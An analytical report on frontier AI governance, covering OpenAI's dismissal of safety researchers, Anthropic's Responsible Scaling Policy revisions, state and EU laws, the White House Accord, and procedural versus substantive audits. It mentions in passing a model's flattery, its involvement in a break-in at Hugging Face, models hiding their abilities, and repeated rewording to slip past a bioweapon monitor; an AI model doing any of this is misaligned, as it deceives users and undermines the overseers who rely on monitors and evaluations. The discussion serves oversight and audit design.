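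These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Both sides could agree that Korbak talked to METR and still disagree about whether he told it too much. An outside investigation does not give staff permission to share everything, and a company has good reasons to protect security details and the data of firms its models have broken into. If Wang's account is accurate, she made a mistake and reported it herself, which seems a weak ground for dismissal without something more. OpenAI says there was more but has not said what.

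Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that OpenAI had given no specific reasons for the firings. It has not said publicly which information the three fired employees mishandled, which rules they broke or who made the decision. The three mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody raised with them. It is unclear whether SAG or the SSC knew of the dismissals beforehand, or how they answered the letter. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for its silence, but without these facts outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a security breach, a disagreement about safety, or both.

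SB 53 might not have helped the three dismissed employees much. METR is a private non-profit and not one of the recipients covered by the law, so sharing information with it is not in itself a protected disclosure. The employees would probably need to show that they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to a manager or an authority, and that this report had contributed to their dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

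### What staff expect to happen

An employee deciding whether to use one of these channels has to guess what will follow. The reporter takes nearly all of the risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a researcher thinks a report has a 20 percent chance of improving a decision and a 2 percent chance of ending their career at the company. They might well go ahead. If they see colleagues lose their jobs and raise the second estimate to 15 percent, they might keep quiet, even though the policy hasn't changed.

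The Raising Concerns Policy prohibits even subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, since managers need to be able to do both. Someone who gets a poor review after making an awkward report may never find out whether it was retaliation or honest feedback.

Confidentiality makes it harder for staff to judge how safe a reporting channel is. When Compliance resolves a concern, it tells only the people who need to know, so most staff never learn that the channel worked. But when a security guard walks a colleague out of the building, as Korbak says happened to him, other staff hear about it. Staff are therefore likely to think a channel is more dangerous than it is, even in a company that handles most reports well. Companies could correct this by publishing how many reports they receive, how many lead to a change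 and how often the reporter later leaves. AIWI has called on them to show publicly that their whistleblowing systems work.

Staff also have few good statistics for judging the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk. The figure alone does not show this, because most people raise a concern internally first. If 95 percent of whistleblowers did so and they made up 90 percent of retaliation cases, they would have suffered retaliation at about half the rate of the rest.

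Staff who work with outside evaluators sometimes handle information that can be both a safety finding and a trade secret. For example, an evaluator checking OpenAI's monitoring needs to know which kinds of behaviour the monitors miss, but a competitor or an attacker would like to know that too. Researchers have to share enough to make the evaluation useful without breaking a confidentiality agreement. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers had to judge for themselves how much to say.

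OpenAI could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before each evaluation, what staff may share and who can approve anything else. Staff would then know they were safe if they kept to the agreement, and the company could show exactly how anyone had broken it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations.

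## How does this differ from governing by fixed rules?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release a model after weighing conflicting test results, imperfect safeguards and any dissent that reaches them. A fixed rule would limit their discretion by barring the release of any model that scored above a set threshold. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly avoided such rules. They require companies to follow and document a process for managing risk, but leave the release decision to the companies.

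### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping beginners make biological weapons. It could write the requirement in any of these ways:

- **Rule:** do not release a model that scores 60 percent or more on a set test of laboratory troubleshooting.
- **Principle:** keep the risk that your models will help someone make a biological weapon acceptably low.
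- **Process duty:** before each release, assess this risk by a method you have published, decide whether it is acceptable, and record who decided and why.

If a model answers 55 of the test's 100 questions correctly, the rule allows the company to release it immediately, even though the model's true success rate could easily be above 60 percent. The principle requires the company to consider that possibility, but a regulator who disagrees with its conclusion may not learn of it until the model is public. The process duty also allows the company to release the model, but requires it to record how it assessed the risk, who accepted it and why.

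*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses road traffic to illustrate the difference between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Lawmakers settle what the rule means when they write it, but the principle leaves drivers to decide what is "reasonable" on each trip, and a court may later disagree with them.

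| | Rule | Principle | Process duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, because the company knows the limit in advance | Low, because company and regulator may disagree about "acceptable" | High for the paperwork, low for the decision |
| Fit to new risks | Poor until someone rewrites the rule | Good if the principle is broad | Good if the company looks for new risks |
| How a company could game it | Train for the test, or retake it | Argue that almost any risk is acceptable | Write good documents for a decision it has already made |
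| Ease of checking | Easy: compare the score with the limit | Hard: repeat the whole judgement | Easy to see that the documents exist, hard to see whether they are right |

A company could game the rule by repeating the test. A model with a true success rate of 65 percent should fail, but it has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring below 60 on any one set of 100 questions. If the company runs the test five times with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to about half. The government could ban repeat tests, specify how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, and forbid training on similar questions. Each addition would close a gap, but a company that followed all of them could still release a dangerous model.

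A rule also covers only the danger its writers had in mind. A limit on laboratory troubleshooting would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery or the break-in at Hugging Face. Schuett and colleagues give an example of a principle that arguably covers both: "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". But it does not specify testing for flattery, so OpenAI's staff could have believed in good faith that they were complying without doing so.

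Schuett and colleagues treated rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum, and argued that some requirements should be more detailed than others. They recommended that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build the regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, more of the principles should become rules.

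Two of the stated assumptions behind this advice conflict. Developers are assumed to be best placed to invent new safety practices, which is a reason to give them discretion, but their incentives are also assumed not to match the public interest, which is a reason to withhold it. Close oversight is supposed to resolve the conflict. If a government adopts the principles but never hires people who can question how a company applies them, it has given discretion to the party with the most to gain from misusing it, and even a crude rule might protect the public better.

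### Regulating how a company manages itself

A law that imposes process duties is an example of *management-based regulation*, in which the government directs companies to plan how they will meet a public goal and lets them choose the means (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). The two more traditional approaches are technology-based regulation, which prescribes equipment or methods, and performance-based regulation, which prescribes a result.

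A technology-based food safety law might require a fish cannery to heat every can to a set temperature for a set time. A performance-based law might limit the bacteria in the finished product. Under a management-based law, the cannery has to work out where contamination could happen on its own production line, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records for inspectors.

Coglianese and Lazer found that this approach can work well when the government has trouble measuring the result and when companies differ so much that one method would not suit them all. AI clearly meets the first condition, since nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. It meets the second less well, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they use broadly similar methods. But those methods change so fast that a technical rule written for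 one year's models may not suit the next year's, which gives lawmakers a similar reason to be flexible.

In a working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote that management-based regulation moves discretion over policy from the government to the company. It also makes more work for regulators, who have to get involved at several stages of production and decide what counts as "good management", which is often unclear. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash called the government a "meta-regulator" that tells organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

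Both halves of that arrangement matter for AI. A company can hold every required meeting and file every required report while its executives approve each launch on the date they had already chosen. To notice this, a regulator would need staff who can read a safety case and see that it relies twice on the same weak test, because counting the reports would not reveal the problem.

### Anthropic's trouble with fixed numbers

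Anthropic is a good test of these arguments because it began with fairly specific rules and gave many of them up. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, as Schuett and colleagues noted. The biosafety guidelines are detailed enough to cover where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. Laboratory staff can follow them because they generally know which pathogen they are handling and how it spreads, whereas Anthropic was setting numbers for models that did not yet exist.

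The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to run evaluations at least every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, a clear breach that anyone could confirm from the dates. But Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve how they drew out the model's abilities, and that this produced better evaluations. If so, the decision-makers had better evidence than they would have had if the company had met the deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

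A second shortfall arose because the policy set a more precise requirement than the science could support. It called for tests showing that a model would remain below a dangerous level even with about six times the effective compute. Anthropic was supposed to test again after every fourfold increase, so this sixfold buffer would have left some room for error. In one field, however, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It explained that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

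In a third case, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy with tasks it considered better. The policy was unclear about whether Anthropic had to amend the text first. Here too, following the rule exactly might have meant using a worse test.

Anthropic concluded from its review that its policies needed more flexibility. Its explanations are plausible, and it volunteered them, but a company that can loosen a deadline after missing it is not very constrained. An independent regulator might also have accepted the new interval, but it would not have been relaxing a deadline it had to meet itself.

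The threshold for automating research caused a different problem, because it had no number. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic knows what its junior researchers do, but no test score covers the whole job, which includes noticing that an experiment is pointless and asking the right colleague for help. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. By then, the company had largely stopped relying on the threshold. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

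Under that promise, Anthropic would examine the danger routinely, without first having to settle whether a model equalled a junior researcher. The promise was also easier to keep than the old requirement because a report can conclude that a risk remains. Previously, once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and dealt with them.

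Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a more quantitative replacement threshold. A model crosses it if it could take over from all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, or two years of progress in one, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

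Anthropic added this explanation because readers had found the wording in version 3.0 unclear. Some could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Even with the clarification, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Two careful people could make different estimates and reach opposite conclusions about the same year.

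### The promise to pause

In its largest change, version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. That promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund traced an escape clause through the earlier versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who took the promise as unconditional.

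Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If it stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but said it wanted to prepare for it.

Strict consequences also discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means a pause or very expensive security, the people who decide have a strong incentive to find that it has not. This applies to any fixed threshold that a company administers itself. Anthropic also found that listing the exact controls for future abilities was "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue. The strongest security standards, roughly those needed to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model,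 are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Critics reply that a commitment matters only when it stops a company from doing something it wants to do, and that a flexible commitment fails in exactly those cases. Williams and Freund report that some people said they had lost trust in Anthropic after the change, reasoning that if the company could drop its best-known promise, it could drop the new ones. Williams and Freund also worried that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause, and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the reports that came with it.

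They nevertheless ended up with a mostly favourable view. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because using the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. But they added that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that thinks only collective action will work should push harder for regulation.

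Both kinds of commitment appear to be flexible in practice. Anthropic removed its fixed promise before it ever had to keep it. OpenAI read a disputed safeguard narrowly when GPT-5.3-Codex was ready to launch, and wrote its Critical standard after it had a Critical model. The more specific wording did help outsiders see the change. Anthropic had to publish and defend a new policy, and critics could quote OpenAI's own table against it. They would have had little to quote if either company had promised only to "manage risks responsibly".

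Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, which apply to models that can automate research on the scale described above. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their protection or wait until it can. Both conditions require good information about rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, which Anthropic admitted it will often lack, so the promises may seldom take effect. Version 3.1 states explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

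The procedural promises are firmer. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy openly limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The weakness of such a duty is that a reviewer could confirm that the right executives received a Risk Report on time without assessing whether the report was credible.

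### What public rules require

Williams and Freund noted that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. These laws and rules therefore share the frameworks' preference for process, but their legal force varies.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
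| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Criteria for accepting risk, assigned responsibilities and a report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Duties close to those in SB 53, with faster incident reports |
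| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight |

The EU Code comes closest to governing the release decision. A company that signs it has to define tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its models have not reached, and say how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. This is still management-based regulation because the company chooses the criteria, but waiting until launch day to set them would break the Code. Such a requirement should expose gaps like OpenAI's lack of a Critical standard in August 2026.

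The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for managing it, for supporting and monitoring the managers, and for assurance (checking that these arrangements work). Many older industries separate roles in a similar way. For each model, the company must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it judged the risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

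California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, but it sets no level of ability at which they must stop. The framework must describe how the developer assesses this risk, how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance makes sure this happens. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

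The duty to follow the plan is important because not every law of this type includes one. Massachusetts has long required factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it doesn't require them to carry out the plan. Under SB 53, a company's own promise works almost like a rule. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise one.

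As it became law, New York's RAISE Act changed from setting a principle to requiring a process. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard that a court could have applied to the release itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace the prohibition with duties modelled on California's SB 53. Under the agreed terms, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

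The original prohibition would have been hard to apply. There is no accepted way to calculate the risk from a model or decide when that risk is unreasonable, and a developer might have found out where the limit was only through a lawsuit. But the prohibition would have let the state challenge a bad decision even if the company had followed its own procedure perfectly. Under the agreed terms, New York will mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do.

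### How OpenAI turned legal duties into roles and records

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller document that the EU Code requires. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. Manipulation is not one of the three kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, so the legal document is broader in this respect. But OpenAI called its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

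Each risk has up to three tiers. When residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. When the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate the justification. This document draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It is more useful than a bare approval because a reader who later learns that one of those conditions has occurred can ask why the model is still available.

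OpenAI writes up the results in what the EU Code calls a Safety and Security Model Report, which also serves as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. For models covered by the EU rules, it updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer than before, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. A company that releases models often could use that last exception often. This would do little harm if customers moved to the new model promptly, but some keep using old ones.

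Responsibility is also divided by jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible under SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible under the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. European regulators therefore have a company and board to question, although the people who train the models and approve their release work mostly in California. The framework does not specify what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with a launch that the chief executive had approved.

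More people are involved in changing OpenAI's framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the heads of several safety and security functions and other executives can propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. It reassesses the framework at least once a year. The published records are useful because outsiders can compare versions and see what OpenAI has relaxed, but they go out of date quickly. For example, Head of Preparedness is one of the listed posts, and the person who held it has since moved to other work.

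The framework is least specific about the release decision. It states that OpenAI "may" approve a model when the risk is acceptable, but not who approves it, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

The two documents also treat the most dangerous models differently. The Frontier Governance Framework's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but only the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires a halt to development at that level. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't cover that commitment. However, the Frontier Governance Framework makes continued development depend on acceptable risk, so a prosecutor might argue that this condition also requires a halt.

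Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its own framework separate from the compliance framework for its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund noted. This makes sense because laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and a company may want to try an ambitious safety practice without risking a fine if it fails.

### The White House Accord

The American federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

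1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

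Some companies already had parts of this, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's promise of outside reviews of its procedures. The second layer is a bigger change for the industry, because most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed in 2025 had nothing on internal audit. None of the four layers specifies who approves a release or how much risk is too much, so a company could satisfy them all while its chief executive kept the same freedom to launch.

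The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it now owns.

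The order of these deadlines is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee's review is also less firm than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The standards are due by the same date, so some committees may be reviewing controls that are only days old. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

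Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calling the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions open.

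Pascal's objection is strong when a company would lose a lot by complying. Hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a major model, so the six companies may well meet the December deadline without showing how they would respond to an auditor who told them to stop. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company could move in that direction on its own by writing its accord promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, and California could then penalise it for breaking them.

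## How can an outsider check a decision that rests on judgement?

In a *procedural audit*, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules when it decided to release a model. In a *substantive audit*, the auditor checks whether the conclusion was reasonable given the evidence the company had. Six developers have promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors, who will need to do both kinds of audit because a release can pass one and fail the other.

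### One release, two audits

Suppose a developer requires staff to test the exact version of the model it plans to release, a review group to make a written recommendation, and the chief executive to then give written reasons for the decision. Testers find that a monitor blocks 95 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon. The group recommends release because the monitor stops nearly all such requests, the chief executive agrees in writing, and everyone meets the deadlines.

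A procedural auditor would find nothing wrong. But a user can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Unless the company suspends people who keep trying, it had no good reason to call the risk low, and a substantive auditor should object.

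Now suppose the company does suspend them, and its tests show that the model knows too little biology to help anyone. This time the chief executive approves the launch by phone on Monday, two days before the review group's recommendation arrives. The conclusion was reasonable, but the company broke its rules. The breach matters even though it caused no harm, because the chief executive would presumably have approved the launch even if the group had been about to report a serious flaw.

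A substantive auditor also must not judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose a company correctly estimates that a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident, and accepts that risk for good reasons. If it makes 100 such decisions, about one will lead to a serious incident, even though that decision was no worse than the others. The auditor needs to find out what the decision-maker knew at the time, and whether a competent person could have reached the same conclusion from it. Competent people can disagree, so the auditor should object only if the evidence cannot support the conclusion, and not merely because they would have been more cautious.

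### The records an auditor needs

To reconstruct what the decision-maker knew, an auditor needs records from before, during and after the decision.

| Record | Procedural test | Substantive test |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model tested | Is it the version the company released? | If not, is there good reason to think the results still apply? |
| Dated test reports | Did staff finish them before the decision? | Do the results support the summary, given their uncertainty? |
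| Recommendation | Did the review body send it to the right person in time? | Does it follow from the reports? |
| Dissent | Did objections reach the decision-maker in the objectors' own words? | Did anyone answer the strongest objection with evidence? |
| Decision with reasons | Did the authorised person sign it before the launch? | Do the reasons deal with the residual risk and the objections? |
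| Exceptions | Did someone with authority approve each one and set an end date? | Did other measures make up for the missing ones? |
| Later review | Did it happen when the company said it would? | Did the company change its assessment when new evidence contradicted it? |

Dates matter most in the procedural tests, because a memo written after a launch can make a hasty decision look careful. Before the launch, a company can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of its memo, a short code calculated from the file, without showing anyone the memo itself. Any later edit to the file would change the code, so when the company hands over the memo months later, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that the memo was written before the launch and hasn't been changed since.

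Some of these records may not exist. For example, OpenAI's chief executive does not have to reply in writing when rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although an auditor would most want written reasons in those cases.

Documents alone can't show whether an empty dissent file means that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object, so an auditor also has to talk to staff. Exceptions to safeguards are hard to check on paper too. For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms its contractors used, and a reviewer who read only about the approved safeguards would have had no reason to suspect it. An auditor could catch such a failure by sending a harmless test request, designed to trigger the classifiers, through every route to the model and checking which routes let it through.

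### Internal audit and the three lines

A company can have its own staff do much of this checking. In corporate governance, an internal audit function is a unit within the company that assesses whether its risk management works, is independent of senior managers, and reports to the board of directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that the leading AI companies should set up such units, and found no public sign that any had.

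Schuett based the argument on the *three lines model*, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second is specialists who help, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. At an AI developer, the teams that build and launch models would be in the first line, and a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fit best in the second. It could not serve as the third, because the chief executive appoints its members and receives its advice.

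The third line, internal audit, exists because directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In a company with all three lines, a chief risk officer might report to the board that the risk from a new model is low. The head of internal audit would then tell the board how far to trust that report, for example by explaining that the method behind it is flawed.

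Schuett suggested several tasks for internal auditors at an AI developer:

- They could examine how the company chooses its evaluations, and ask what other developers test for.
- They could use early results to predict later ones, to learn how well test scores generalise.
- They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that favour a launch.
- They could hire outsiders to attack the company's security.
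- They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its safety framework or only ticks the boxes.

They could also take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who distrusts management may be more willing to talk to someone who answers to the board, and the information would stay inside the company. Such a contact might have been useful to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because much of that dispute was about what staff could tell people outside the company.

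Evidence from other industries on the benefits of internal audit is encouraging but weak. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Methods for preventing fraud are also better established than methods for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

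Schuett also described three limitations, one of which is that internal audit causes friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He countered that a rushed release can be expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. However, auditors checking for catastrophic risk might not have caught a factual error in a demo.

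Internal auditors struggle to stay independent because they work alongside the executives they check, who often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore recommended outside auditors as well. Finding skilled auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly, because few people know both AI and auditing. Companies would have to train auditors in AI, AI governance experts in auditing, or both. When Schuett wrote, there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Without one, an auditor may check whatever is easiest, such as dates and signatures.

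The public would not learn the results of even an excellent internal audit, because the auditors report to the board. Outsiders would have to trust the directors to act on the findings.

### How Anthropic's reports get an outside review

Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review that covers only procedure. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has also promised to work towards substantive reviews, in which outside organisations read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their comments. The company calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

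The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any hide material that matters to a disagreement. Anthropic can withhold text from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the text is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

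An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each determine that the public version leaves out that much. Employees who see the complete report can also complain if they think the public version hides too much.

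Combining the conditions makes sense because outsiders can check an unredacted report. But the capability condition is circular. Whether a model has crossed the threshold is one of the main things an outsider would want to check, yet review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic concludes that it has. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short, the rule does not require an external review.

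Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever Anthropic has concluded about the models. It must also approve the choice of reviewers, so executives cannot pick a friendly one by themselves. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on continued work with AI developers. However, the Trust can ask for a private review, in which case the public may learn nothing from it.

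Reviewers' criticism usually comes too late to influence the decision they are reviewing, though it can influence the next one. After the two executives approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the Trust, then sends it to the reviewers within a week. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later make this a requirement.

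### METR's check on the August Risk Report

The evaluator METR had already tried a broader kind of outside check. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole, and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated regularly without waiting for a launch. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

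From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic on the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

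METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration.

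Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. A factor of 2 is well inside METR's interval, so the index alone could not show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Anthropic had to make a judgement in its August Risk Report, and outsiders could read only the public version of its reasoning.

In that version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the company had been less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration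 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that a gap remained, and they could not have known how small it was. A procedural auditor could easily have missed this, because Anthropic had published the report on schedule and disclosed its redactions. Detecting it required someone who could compare the two versions and redo the calculation.

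METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown that METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed one of the steps that led to it.

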